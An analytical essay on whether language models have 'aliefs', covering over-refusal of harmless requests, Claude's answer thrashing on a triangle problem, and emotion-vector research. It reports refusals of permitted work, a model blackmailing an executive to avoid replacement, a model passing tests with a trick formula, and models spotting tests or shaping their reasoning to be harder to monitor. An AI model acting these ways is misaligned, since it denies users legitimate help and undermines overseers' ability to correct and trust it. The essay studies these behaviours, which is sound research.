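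No experiment here directly tests whether a model still refuses after stating that a request is harmless. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of models with and without extended reasoning. On the elaborately justified questions, reasoning roughly halved Sonnet 4.5's refusals, from 11.7 to 5.3 percent, and cut Haiku 4.5's by about a third. The percentages don't show whether the models judged the questions harmless or harmful in their reasoning before the remaining refusals.

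Retraining reduces these refusals, and it works best with examples close to the cue. Reassurance within the request doesn't work reliably. The filing cabinet request included the word "legally", yet after training, the model refused 71 percent of requests of that kind, and the long justifications seem to have made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to refuse. Instructing the model to consider what the user is actually asking might work better.

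### Caution, policy or mistake

Some refusals may come from reasonable caution. Suppose a model judges that a request has probability p of being harmful, and that helping with a harmful request is C times as bad as refusing a harmless one. It does better to refuse when p · C is greater than 1 − p, which means when:

p > 1 / (1 + C)

If C is 99, the model should refuse any request with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. It would then refuse many requests that it estimates are almost certainly harmless, and these refusals would be consistent with its estimates.

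Caution explains refusals of prompts that could plausibly be either innocent or harmful. A question about retrieving documents from an office could come from an employee or a thief, and a question about a virus could come from a student or someone planning an attack. Caution may also explain Sonnet 4.5's reaction to long justifications, since people rarely defend an innocent question at length. But it doesn't explain refusing to kill a Python process, because that request has no plausible harmful interpretation. It also doesn't explain refusing school mathematics problems.

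Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suggest that models often don't weigh the interpretations at all, and that safety reasoning can act as a "rubber stamp" for a response the model has already settled on. They gave 1,000 harmful requests to four open models and found that the models rarely considered anything unsafe in their reasoning. When they did, their final answers tended to become unsafe too. This is indirect evidence about over-refusal because the requests were clearly harmful, and going straight to a refusal is appropriate when a harmful request has only one interpretation.

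Kim and Kumar's remedy is to reward the two parts of a reply for opposite things. On harmful training requests, the reasoning earns a reward for exploring the harmful interpretation, and the final answer earns one for being safe. A separate program, M, scores the harmfulness of each part from 0 to 1:

reward for reasoning = min(M(reasoning), 0.3)

reward for answer = 1 − M(answer)

A reply that refuses at once, with harmfulness scores of 0.02 for both its reasoning and its answer, gets a reward of 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.00. A reply whose reasoning scores 0.5 and whose answer scores 0.02 gets 0.3 + 0.98 = 1.28. The reward for the reasoning is capped at 0.3, so the model has no incentive to make its reasoning more harmful than that. On harmless requests, the model is rewarded for being helpful.

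When every token received the combined reward, the reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests got worse. Kim and Kumar therefore rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately. The resulting model has only 1.5 billion weights, but it balanced safety against over-refusal better than other open models of its size and about as well as one with 7 billion. If the improvement comes from the model comparing interpretations, as they argue, then part of over-refusal is a failure to resolve ambiguity rather than an alief, which would be harder to correct by reasoning.

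Another explanation is that the model has learned a policy and follows it without conflict. A shop clerk who must see identification from everyone who buys alcohol will turn away a 70-year-old who has none, without doubting the customer's age or feeling any impulse to refuse. A company might likewise train a model to decline all detailed questions in some area of virology, whoever asks. The rule is about topics, so refusing is consistent with correctly judging that the user is harmless.

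The policy explanation also fits the Llama 3 model that refused 96 percent of school mathematics problems. Those problems contain no alarming words, and the model had apparently learned to refuse almost everything unfamiliar. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, making a model judge a cake harmful made it refuse to help with the cake, which shouldn't happen if refusal always follows a rule about topics.

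A model following a fixed policy should refuse firmly whenever the policy applies. If an alief is competing with other influences instead, the model should sometimes be about equally likely to refuse or answer, and a small added fact should be able to change which is more likely. Researchers could measure this as they did with "walk" and "drive", by comparing the probabilities of the first words of a refusal and of an answer.

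The remaining possibility is that the model mistakenly believes the request is harmful. A model that misunderstood "kill" in the Python question would be like a visitor who sincerely thinks the glass might break. Zhao and colleagues found that refused harmless requests tend to lie near the harmless cluster, but the model may still misjudge some of them. Mistaken belief is a particularly good explanation for the XSTest refusals of López-Ávila and colleagues' politically trained model. Training on refusals may have changed what that model counts as harmful, just as Wu and colleagues' training on first-person reactions seems to have instilled the beliefs behind those reactions.

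An experimenter could test whether the refusals come from a false belief or from alief by measuring where the safe prompts that the model began to refuse fall along its harmfulness direction, before and after training. If the prompts moved toward the harmful cluster, the model acquired a false belief, and its refusals agree with that belief. If they stayed where they were and the model still calls them harmless when asked, the refusals are good candidates for belief-discordant alief.

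## Knowing one answer and writing another

The evidence that over-refusing models represent a request as harmless comes mainly from their activations rather than their writing. In the altered riddles and the car wash question, models that wrote down the relevant fact often then explained it away. The comparison with alief would be stronger if a model asserted the right answer and gave the wrong one in the same passage, without trying to justify the wrong one. Anthropic has occasionally seen this while training its Claude models, and calls it answer thrashing.

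### The area of a triangle

In February 2026, Anthropic published extracts from one episode in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on testing that accompanies a new model. The model was working out the area of a triangle, S, and had reached this equation:

−½S = −12

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model wrote S = 48 with a check mark next to it, and wrote that it was interesting to be getting 48. Later it went back to the equation, multiplied −12 by −2 and got S = 24. On the next line it gave 48 cm² as its final answer.

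The model then wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", but kept doing so. It apologized for the confusion, gave the answer as 48, wrote "NO" and gave it as 24. It wrote in capital letters that it had just typed 48 again, then that a demon had possessed it, and proposed accepting 48 and moving on. Finally, it wrote that it would type 48 in its response because its fingers were clearly possessed. Its written solution correctly derives S = 24, but the next line gives the area as 48.

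### Where the 48 came from

Anthropic often saw this behavior on problems with a wrong answer key. The area of this triangle is 24, but the key had 48, so reinforcement learning rewarded the wrong answer and strengthened the link between this problem and the number 48. Training on problems with correct keys still rewarded correct arithmetic, which would explain why the model could still multiply −12 by −2. Anthropic tentatively concludes that this created a conflict between an answer the model had learned in training and its correct reasoning as it worked on the problem.

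Evidence from inside the model supports this explanation. Researchers can isolate features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognizable idea or output, and use an attribution graph to trace which ones contributed to a particular word. Anthropic traced the answer of 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was active in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. It also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, on a token from the problem statement, and one description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Such descriptions can be wrong, and both analyses cover only this transcript, but both indicate that the model wrote 48 because it recognized the problem, not because it made a slip in the working.

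In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic now attributed thrashing more generally to memorized sequences. It had also found the behavior where no wrong answer key was responsible, including on variable names in code. Suppose a program has a variable called "total_cost", but in many similar programs the same line continues with "total_price". A model could keep writing "total_price" after deciding on "total_cost", even if it had never been rewarded for a mistake, because pretraining alone might create the habit.

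Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly one in 10,000 transcripts. It was about 70 percent less frequent in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly three in 10,000 for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers and gives the correct response, but occasionally it stops and returns an empty answer. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to be common in ordinary use, and did not see it when people tried out Opus 4.6 before its release.

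These figures cover only episodes in which the model notices the problem and struggles with it. If a model derived 24 and then answered 48 without comment, that would not count as thrashing, so the figures may understate how often memorized answers override correct reasoning.

Things other than a memorized answer can also cause this kind of loop. While developing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tested a safeguard that altered the model's capabilities as it ran, to keep people from using the model to build competing AI systems. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that Anthropic describes as similar in kind to answer thrashing. It therefore seems that a loop can occur whenever something keeps interfering with what a model is trying to do. The loop resembles alief only when the interference comes from a learned habit triggered by a cue, rather than from an outside source such as this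 safeguard.

### One token at a time

It may seem strange that a system could work out an answer and then fail to write it down. But a language model doesn't first settle on an answer and then report it. It chooses each token separately, and the probability of a token depends on a score that the model gives it. If s₂₄ and s₄₈ are the scores of the two numbers, the odds of writing 48 instead of 24 are:

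p(48) / p(24) = exp(s₄₈ − s₂₄)

The correct working is part of the text and raises the score of 24, but the problem statement is also part of the text and raises the score of 48. Suppose that when the model is about to state its answer, the working adds 3 points to 24 and the memorized link adds 5 points to 48. The odds are then e² to 1 in favor of 48, so the model writes 48 about 88 percent of the time. Now suppose it has just written "(−12)(−2) =". Text that continues from there almost always gives the product, so the arithmetic might add 10 points to 24. Even if 48 still gets its 5 points, the model almost always writes 24. These numbers are invented, and the two influences are probably not so separate in a real network, but the example shows how the same model can write 24 on one line and 48 on the next without its memory or its arithmetic changing.

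The transcript roughly follows this pattern. The model wrote 24 right after multiplying and right after objecting to a 48, but it tended to write 48 when it was simply stating the answer. The habit should be strongest in that case, because the reward in training depended on the model's answer and not on the steps before it.

The model also can't take back a token. A person who is about to call someone by the wrong name may stop at the first syllable, but a model can only add a correction after the mistake, which stays in the text the model is working from. Models tend to repeat what is already there, so each 48 may make the next one a little more likely, even when it appears in a statement that 48 is wrong.

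This is close to Gendler's account of the Skywalk, where knowing that the glass is safe strengthens one of two competing routines without removing the other.

### The wallet and the triangle

The human case most like this one is Gendler's search for her wallet while she was saying she didn't have it. The cash set off her routine in much the same way that the triangle problem set off a practiced answer, which the model gave soon after working out that it was wrong. Neither case depends on fear or disgust. Anthropic did find activity in features linked to panic and frustration during thrashing, but the explanation of why the model wrote 48 doesn't rely on it.

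Gendler could talk and search at the same time, whereas a model has a single stream of text and has to alternate. A skeptic could therefore argue that the model never held the two answers at once, but believed 24 on one line and 48 on the next. But a model that had come to believe 48 would have no reason to call the 48 it had just written an accident. The derivation of 24 was also still in the text when the model wrote 48, so it had not lost access to the fact in the way that a person forgets one.

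The model's habit was also more persistent than Gendler's. Someone who notices that she is looking for a wallet she left at home will normally stop, but the model repeatedly noticed its mistake and kept writing 48. It was more like a visitor on the Skywalk who trembles while thinking about how strong the glass is.

The habits also have different histories. Reaching for the wallet had worked for Gendler for years before it failed, but 48 was never the right answer to the triangle problem. Still, Gendler thinks aliefs respond to how things usually are, and training had usually rewarded the model for writing 48.

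### The five questions

The cue is the problem itself, since the "say 48" feature was active before any calculation. It is less certain which part matters. An experimenter could test this by renaming the triangle and rewriting the sentences while keeping the geometry the same. If the 48 disappeared, the cue would be the wording. If it remained, the model would be reacting to the type of problem, much as Xue and colleagues' models reacted to opening a filing cabinet however the request described it. The model should produce 24 if given only the equation −½S = −12.

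The evidence of avowal is better in the triangle episode than in any of the other cases. The model stated 24 and explicitly rejected 48. It also derived 24, which is another of Gendler's marks of belief. The response of 48 followed the cue rather than the content, because nothing in the working led to it. The response also persisted after the model had stated the correct fact, which is unclear in the other cases. The models that chose the lions, altered the arithmetic behind −1 or made Fibonacci's rabbits only temporarily infertile all changed what they said to fit the familiar answer. This model left its correct working unchanged and wrote 48 without arguing for it.

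The explanations that might explain the earlier cases don't fit this one either. The model's derivation was correct, so it had not misread the problem. It was not deferring to a user, as the models that went along with impossible requests may have been. It also wasn't hiding anything, because it kept drawing attention to its mistake.

The one possible motive left is reward. During training, 48 was the answer that earned it, so a model that had worked this out might give 48 on purpose. This matters most for the last 48, in the written solution. The model had announced that it would type 48, so in a sense it had decided to, even if the reason it gave was a joke. Someone who keeps getting a word wrong may likewise give up and use the wrong word. The earlier instances are better evidence of an automatic response, because the model wrote them while trying to write 24.

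Telling itself the right answer clearly wasn't enough to rid the model of the habit. But most episodes end with the model recovering, so it can often override the habit within a single transcript, without any change to its weights. Removing the habit would presumably take more training with a corrected answer key. Anthropic doesn't link the lower rate in Mythos Preview to any particular change, so the drop doesn't show that such training works.

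### Changing one's mind

Thrashing is easy to confuse with indecision, partly because Anthropic described it in the Opus 4.6 system card as "oscillating between two candidate answers". That description also fits a transcript in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, in which the model was deciding which local network names a program should support. It settled on two, declared the decision final, added a third, swore, and went back to the original two. It expressed as much exasperation as the model with the triangle.

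But at each step, the model wrote down the option it favored at that moment. It couldn't settle between two defensible choices, and this kind of doubt is one of the explanations that Gendler rules out for the Skywalk. The model with the triangle did consider whether S was 48, but it settled this by doing the multiplication, and from then on it treated the 48s as slips. Anthropic's later definition, in the Mythos Preview card, is better because it describes a model that "intends to say a certain word, but outputs a different one".

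Anthropic estimated how often Claude Mythos 5.1 commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times in one response, and found a lower rate than in any earlier model it compared. But a long episode of either thrashing or indecision could meet that criterion, so the rate doesn't show how common thrashing still is.

### Reasons to discount the written reasoning

All of this treats what the model wrote as a guide to what was happening inside it, but written reasoning can leave things out. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, Anthropic used the activation oracle to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. These signs often appeared in transcripts where the model had not written about any such suspicion. Models can also control what their reasoning contains to some extent. Mythos 5.1 is among the best at this of the models Anthropic has tested,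 which the company considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

These findings show that the text can be incomplete, but the argument for discordance requires only that 24 function as a belief in this episode. The model derived 24, used it to check 48 and repeatedly called 48 a mistake. In the published extracts, it never calls 24 a mistake. This consistency would be hard to explain if the 24s had no influence on what followed. The evidence lacks an attribution graph for the 24s. Anthropic traced the 48 to the problem statement, and tracing the 24s to the arithmetic would show directly that two processes were competing.

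The model's remarks about itself are weaker evidence. It has no fingers, and people often write complaints about typing the wrong thing. During many episodes of thrashing, Anthropic found activity in a feature related to self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping. The model may therefore have borrowed its talk of a demon and possessed fingers from people describing their own slips. This need not undermine the case, since people also use borrowed phrases to describe real slips.

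A more serious possibility is that the imitation also produced the slips. Once the text reads like a comic scene about someone who keeps typing the wrong number, the most natural continuation is for them to type it again. This might explain some of the later 48s, but it can't explain the first, which came before any joke, or the one the model gave as its final answer straight after checking the multiplication.

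An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by changing every 48 in the transcript to 36 and having the model continue from there. The model should keep writing 36 if it was playing out a comic scene, and drift back to 48 if it had memorized the answer. Removing the jokes and leaving the mathematics would be another way to test this.

In interviews that Anthropic held before releasing Opus 4.6, one instance of the model described thrashing as a case in which something outside the model's reasoning overrides its own computation. That is a fair summary of Anthropic's explanation, but it is not independent evidence about what happened. The interviewers had given some instances a draft of the system card, and Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that the model probably lacks reliable introspective access to its own states. The description is also slightly misleading, because the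 arithmetic and the memorized answer come from the same weights. Gendler's routine with the wallet was likewise as much her own as her knowledge that the wallet was in New Haven.

### Whether the model also believes 48

Mandelbaum would probably say that the model has two contradictory beliefs. The activation oracle's phrase, "the standard answer is 48", describes something that can be true or false, not just a tendency to write a number. On this view, the model is like a student who remembers the answer printed at the back of the textbook and then works out a different one.

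Such a student would usually wonder which answer was wrong, and might suspect a misprint. The model checked its working once and then treated 48 as a slip, not as a claim it had to refute. But its remarks may be imitation, so a test that doesn't depend on them would be more convincing. After giving the model the triangle problem, an experimenter could ask for the height of a second triangle with the same area and a base of 8 cm, and have it answer immediately, without written reasoning. If the model answered 12 cm, which follows from an area of 48, the memorized number would be affecting its inferences, as a belief does. If it answered 6 cm, which follows from an area of 24, but still wrote 48 when asked for the area, the memory would affect only the familiar response, as one would expect of an alief.

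The episodes involving variable names are harder to explain as contradictory beliefs. A model could be wrong about the answer to a geometry problem, but a variable in a new program has whatever name the program gives it. A model that keeps writing another name is probably continuing a sequence of words it has seen very often, even after choosing a different word, rather than acting on a false belief about what the variable is called.

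## Whether there can be alief without feeling

A Skywalk visitor sees the drop, the sight frightens her, and the fear makes her tremble and hang back. If fear links the sight to the reaction, a language model that feels nothing has only the cue, such as the word "kill", and the response, such as a refusal. A phone's autocorrect also reacts to a cue whatever its owner means, as when it turns "were" into "we're", and nobody says that the phone alieves anything. On this view, a model's refusals and stock answers are trained responses, and calling them aliefs only suggests a mental life that may not exist.

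The autocorrect comparison is a little unfair, because autocorrect has no state that works like a belief for its changes to contradict. The model had derived 24 but kept writing 48, and its output described the 48s as accidents. If its habit still falls short of alief, the reason must be that it lacks feeling.

### How much feeling Gendler requires

Two passages in *Alief and Belief* support the objection. Gendler lists "the experience of some affective or emotional state" among the components of a typical alief, and she remarks that an alief occurs in the brain of a conscious subject. Read literally, either passage implies that a language model can't have aliefs unless it has experiences, and nobody has shown that one does.

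Gendler then loosens the first requirement so as not to exclude states that lack an obvious affective component, or that don't clearly prepare a movement, so long as they sufficiently resemble the typical cases. A model's habit could count under this wording, but she doesn't say how much resemblance is enough. In both the Skywalk case and the triangle episode, a cue triggers an automatic response that conflicts with what the person or model had worked out. But the model has no body and, as far as anyone knows, no point of view.

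The loosened account also still requires a conscious subject. A person who reaches for a missing wallet without any particular emotion is still conscious, so the wallet case shows at most that alief can occur without emotion. It is unclear how strictly Gendler means to require a conscious subject. The requirement appears in her comments on the definition rather than in the definition itself, just after she says she inclines toward physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states. She may only be describing where aliefs occur in people and other animals, the only cases she considers.

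Gendler also wavers over how many places "alieve" has. Her official version has four, a subject S and the three parts of the cluster, so that S alieves R-A-B. The simpler alternative, "S alieves R", has two and would apply when S's associations with R become active and so salient to her thinking, feelings and behavior. We could then say that a model believes the cowboy leaves on Monday but alieves the original riddle.

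The two-place version doesn't remove feeling, because the associations still have to be affectively salient. But it requires salience where the four-place version requires an experience, and salience is easier to look for in a machine. The drawback is that "S alieves R" is easily turned into "S alieves that something is so", a tendency Gendler herself notes in phrases such as "alieve that it is dangerous". Saying that a model alieves that the area is 48 sounds very much like saying that it has a second, contradictory belief, which is how Mandelbaum would describe it.

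### If feeling is essential

The best argument that alief requires feeling comes from Nagel's account of the Skywalk, in which seeing the drop makes people anxious and the anxiety makes them hesitate. People who have grown used to the glass still see the canyon beneath them and presumably still associate heights with falling, but they walk on because they are no longer afraid. Feeling also explains why different cues produce the same reaction. Fudge shaped like feces, rubber vomit and a new bedpan look quite different, but they all disgust people.

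The wallet search, one of Gendler's opening examples, is a problem for this position because it involves almost no feeling. A defender could point to a trace of worry in her remark to her friend, as she searched, that it was a lot of cash to carry loose. But if a worry that faint is enough, requiring feeling excludes almost nothing in people, particularly if Mandelbaum is right that every concept carries a slight feeling.

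It would be more consistent to drop the wallet search from the list and call it a habit. The triangle episode would then be a habit too, since it resembles the wallet search more than any other human case. Over-refusal would be the main remaining candidate for alief, because it at least looks like drawing back from danger.

Nagel doesn't take this position. She points out that Gendler says aliefs "typically" include a feeling, which suggests that some don't. She adds that moods such as sadness include feeling without being aliefs. This second point is weaker, because it shows only that feeling isn't enough to make something an alief, and feeling could still be necessary.

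### Representing an emotion, being driven by it, feeling it

Another position is that fear matters to alief because of its effects, regardless of how it feels. When someone looks down from a height, fear ranks retreat above other actions, makes it urgent, prepares the body for it and keeps attention on the drop. On this view, if some state inside a model had the same effects, the model would have the affective part of an alief in the only sense needed to explain its behavior.

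Testing whether a model can have alief without feeling requires distinguishing three claims. The first is that the model represents an emotion, as a reader can understand that a character is desperate without being desperate. The second is that this representation affects the model's behavior, so that strengthening it changes what the model does. The third is that the model feels the emotion. Experiments can establish the first two, and the functional position depends only on those.

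The most detailed experiments come from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions, much as Zhao and colleagues calculated their harmfulness direction. They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, and called the resulting directions "emotion vectors".

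The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, though the user was cheerful in both versions. The model evidently represented the danger as well as the mood of the text.

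The vectors also affect what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and ranked the activities by Elo score, as chess players are ranked. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Changing how a person ranks their options is also one of the ways fear affects them on the Skywalk.

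Two further tests concerned misconduct. In one, the model plays an office assistant that discovers that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, it must write a function that adds up a list faster than any honest method can, but a formula that works only on the test lists will pass. The researchers added or subtracted a vector at 5 percent of the usual size of the activations. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or used the trick formula, in percent.

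| | Blackmail | Trick formula |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22 | 30 |
| "Desperate" added | 72 | 100 |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| "Calm" added | 0 | 0 |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66 | 100 |

These are large effects, though the blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. When the researchers added "desperate" in the programming task, the model cheated in composed prose. A representation of an emotion can therefore change a model's conduct without showing in its written reasoning, so something like alarm could influence a refusal that contains no emotional language.

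Steering shows what a representation can do when researchers turn it up, rather than what it does unaided. Sofroniew and colleagues also have some evidence from the model without steering. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, the versions that activated "desperate" more strongly tended to produce more blackmail.

### Emotion or situation?

Smaller models have similar representations. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found that their emotion vectors again differ mainly in valence, or how pleasant the emotion is. The correlation between the main dimension of variation and valence reached 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found emotion representations arranged by valence and arousal, or intensity, and treats the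 agreement between independent studies as evidence that models develop coherent representations of emotion.

That agreement supports only the first of the three claims. A model trained on human writing should learn that grief and sadness go together and that joy is unlike either. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the arrangement surprising, and think a much simpler program applied to the same stories might recover it.

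The steering results are better evidence, but they have another possible explanation. Stories about desperate characters are also about people who have run out of time or options, so the "desperate" vector may represent that kind of situation rather than the emotion. Adding it would then be like telling the model that it has no way out. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot separate an emotion from the circumstances that usually go with it.

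It matters a great deal for the functional position whether the vector tracks a character's belief about her situation or her feeling. Someone who takes a drastic step because she thinks she is trapped is acting on something like a belief, while the Skywalk visitor trembles although she thinks she is safe. Stories in which a character has one without the other, such as one about a character who stays calm with no options left, would help to show which the vector tracks.

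In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Sofroniew and colleagues treat the function of an emotion as sorting situations and shaping outputs, which is only a fragment of what emotions do in living things. Human sadness outlasts the bad news that caused it, but the emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The same vectors also represent the feelings of the user and of characters in stories, so they aren't tied to the model's own part in the conversation. When Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to find a lasting emotional state in a speaker, it did well on their test dialogues but gave mostly meaningless results on other text.

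These are good reasons to doubt that Claude has emotions like a person's, but they count for less against alief, because the feeling in an alief can be brief. The jolt of urgency from a watch set fast lasts only a moment, and the fear on the Skywalk needs to last only as long as the visitor can see the drop. A state that the cue triggers anew at each word could play the same role.

A more specific difficulty is that the fear in a belief-discordant alief doesn't depend on what the person believes. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling some emotion with users who said they were not. In the early layers, the vector for that emotion responded similarly to the emotion word in both cases. In the later layers, it stayed high for users who reported the emotion and fell nearly to zero for those who denied it. The researchers say the later layers are also the ones that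 shape the reply.

By that stage, the model's representation follows the meaning of the sentence, whereas Rozin's subjects kept hesitating over a bottle labelled "not poison". In this test, the vectors behave more like a considered assessment than an alief. However, the test concerned reports of feelings and included nothing that sounded dangerous but was harmless. A discordant alief would require a vector such as "afraid" to stay strongly active in the later layers while the model represented the request as harmless.

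### What the emotion readings show during answer thrashing

Anthropic averaged the activity of emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview over 40 episodes in which the model intended one answer and wrote another. Activity for negative emotions, particularly "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged", rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled and returned to normal when the model recovered. Activity for "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern.

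On the Skywalk, the fear comes before the hesitation. Here the change came with the first wrong answer, so it looks like a reaction to that mistake. Gendler might have felt annoyed when she noticed she was searching for a wallet she didn't have, but the annoyance wouldn't have caused the search. In the triangle episode, the "say 48" feature was already active in the problem statement, which explains the first 48 without appealing to emotion.

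Emotion might still help to keep the loop going. A person who gets flustered over a mispronounced word often mispronounces it again, and a model in which "outraged" is active might do something similar. To find out, researchers could add the "calm" vector just after the first wrong answer and count how many more times the model repeats that answer. If adding the vector didn't change the count, the emotion vectors would reflect the struggle without affecting it.

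The panic and frustration features aren't specific to thrashing. The panic feature that Anthropic found during thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6 was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimated that it was active in about 0.5 percent of training episodes, more than ten times the implied rate of thrashing. The frustration feature was also active when the model got stuck on a hard integral and kept arriving at I = I.

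Mythos Preview showed the same pattern when a tool it needed for a simple question returned nothing. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. "Desperate" rose gradually over 847 attempts, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted and redrafted an apology. These cases, like thrashing, involved repeated failure, which the vectors seem to follow. None of these cases involved a conflict between a habit and a belief.

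The instance of Claude Opus 4.6 that described thrashing as an override of its own computation also suggested that if it had any bad experiences, such a conflict was a likely place for them. This is weak evidence about experience, since a model can produce such an argument from what people have written about compulsion. But on that account, too, the feeling would result from the conflict, whereas the objection from the Skywalk requires a feeling that produces the conflict.

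The probes also don't show whether the model felt anything. Anthropic doesn't take their readings as evidence about subjective experience in either direction. It also compared the readings with a second model's ratings of how much emotion Mythos Preview expressed in its answers to 450 questions about its own circumstances. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, so even the strongest accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. In one answer, Mythos Preview described "something that functions like resistance" and added that this wasn't exactly distress. The second model found little expressed emotion, but the activity of concepts related to depression was two standard deviations above average. Such a reading might reveal a hidden state, or the probes might be responding to the subject under discussion.

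### Refusals and the missing measurement

Over-refusal is where something like fear would matter most, but it seems that no one has measured a model's emotion vectors while it refuses a harmless request. Sofroniew and colleagues looked at refusals of harmful requests, and found the "angry" vector active in training transcripts in which Claude refused to help design features meant to addict children. The vector was also active throughout the model's reasoning about a request to get more money out of young, low-income players of a gambling-like game, and less active once the model refused. But in those cases the anger, or the representation of it, agreed with the model's judgment that the request was harmful, so there was no discordance to explain.

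Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, come closer, although they varied the user's emotion and didn't measure the model's. They took 512 requests, some harmful and some harmless, and made a second version of each by adding an emotional statement in the first person at the start. The request itself stayed the same. They measured the tendency to refuse before the model wrote anything, much as Li and colleagues measured the preference for walking over driving:

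M = ln p(words that open a refusal) − ln p(words that open a helpful answer)

For harmless requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the emotional statement raised M by 0.73 on average, roughly doubling the odds that the model would open with a refusal. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 17.2 to 21.4 percent. Qwen3-8B also shifted toward refusing harmless requests. Neither model shifted consistently on harmful requests.

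The emotional statement works as a cue here, since it changes the response without changing what the user wants. The change may still be reasonable in some cases, because the same answer can be riskier for a person in distress than for a calm one. Miao and colleagues also give an example in which the model, instead of declining, comforts the user and never answers the question. That might be an automatic response to distress, but it doesn't look much like fear.

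Miao and colleagues then tried to undo the effect. They calculated the average change that emotional statements caused in features related to refusal and subtracted it as the model ran. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 21.4 to 18.8 percent, and the model still complied with none of the harmful ones. As a control, they subtracted a change in a random direction, which lowered refusals of harmless requests almost as much, to 19.5 percent, but made the model comply with 7.7 percent of the harmful ones. The part of the change they isolated is therefore related to refusing harmful requests, but its effect on over-refusal is modest. We learn from this how the user's emotion leads to a refusal, but not whether the model represents an emotion of its own in the process.

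They also cite Sun et al. (2026), a different group from the Sun and colleagues who worked on visual illusions. That study found directions for valence and arousal in models' activations that are associated with changes in refusal. A link between representations of emotion and refusal is therefore plausible, but the study concerned harmful requests.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process and also ask it how to stop one. Just before each reply, they would measure the activity of emotion vectors such as "afraid" and "angry", and use a probe to check that the model represented both requests as equally harmless. If the emotion vectors were more active for "kill", adding the "calm" vector would show whether they contributed to the refusal. If the refusals continued at the same rate, the word "kill" would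 be causing them without anything that functions like fear.

### If feeling is optional

The third position takes Gendler's loosened wording literally. Some aliefs, such as the wallet search, have no obvious feeling in them, and a model's habits could be others. Nagel supplies the best argument for this position. She thinks two features set alief apart, a representation that needn't be accurate and action without a desire, and neither involves feeling. The 48s have both features. The model's working did not revise the learned link between the problem and the number, and that link produced the answer while the model was trying to write a different one.

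An account of alief that makes feeling optional still has to require a readied response if it is to be useful. Gendler's loosened wording also allows an alief with no clearly readied movement, but without the feeling or the readiness to act, only an association remains. A language model consists largely of associations, so completing "To be or not to" with "be" would then count as an alief. The interesting cases also require a conflict with the model's stated beliefs.

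Alief without feeling resembles a stubborn habit. Someone who changed her password yesterday may type the old one this morning, notice, and type it again. "Habit" already describes this, but calling it an alief adds the claim that it is the same kind of response as people's reactions to the Skywalk and the cyanide label, and so should behave like them in certain respects. Some of these, such as persisting while the subject states the truth, don't involve feeling, so we can check whether a model's habit shares them without knowing whether the model feels anything.

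Other expectations depend on feeling, or on something that plays the same role. The response should get stronger as the cue becomes more alarming, spread to things that are alarming in the same way even if they look or sound quite different, and weaken when something calms the subject without changing what she believes.

For the 48s, the evidence so far fits the habit version better, since the emotion vectors rose only once the wrong answer had appeared. For refusals, the question is open. Refusals spread in López-Ávila and colleagues' politically trained model as alarm might, but a broad category of "dangerous requests" would produce the same spread without alarm. If adding "calm" reduced refusals of harmless questions but did not change the 48s, something would be playing the role of fear in the refusals, and the 48s would be more like the old password.
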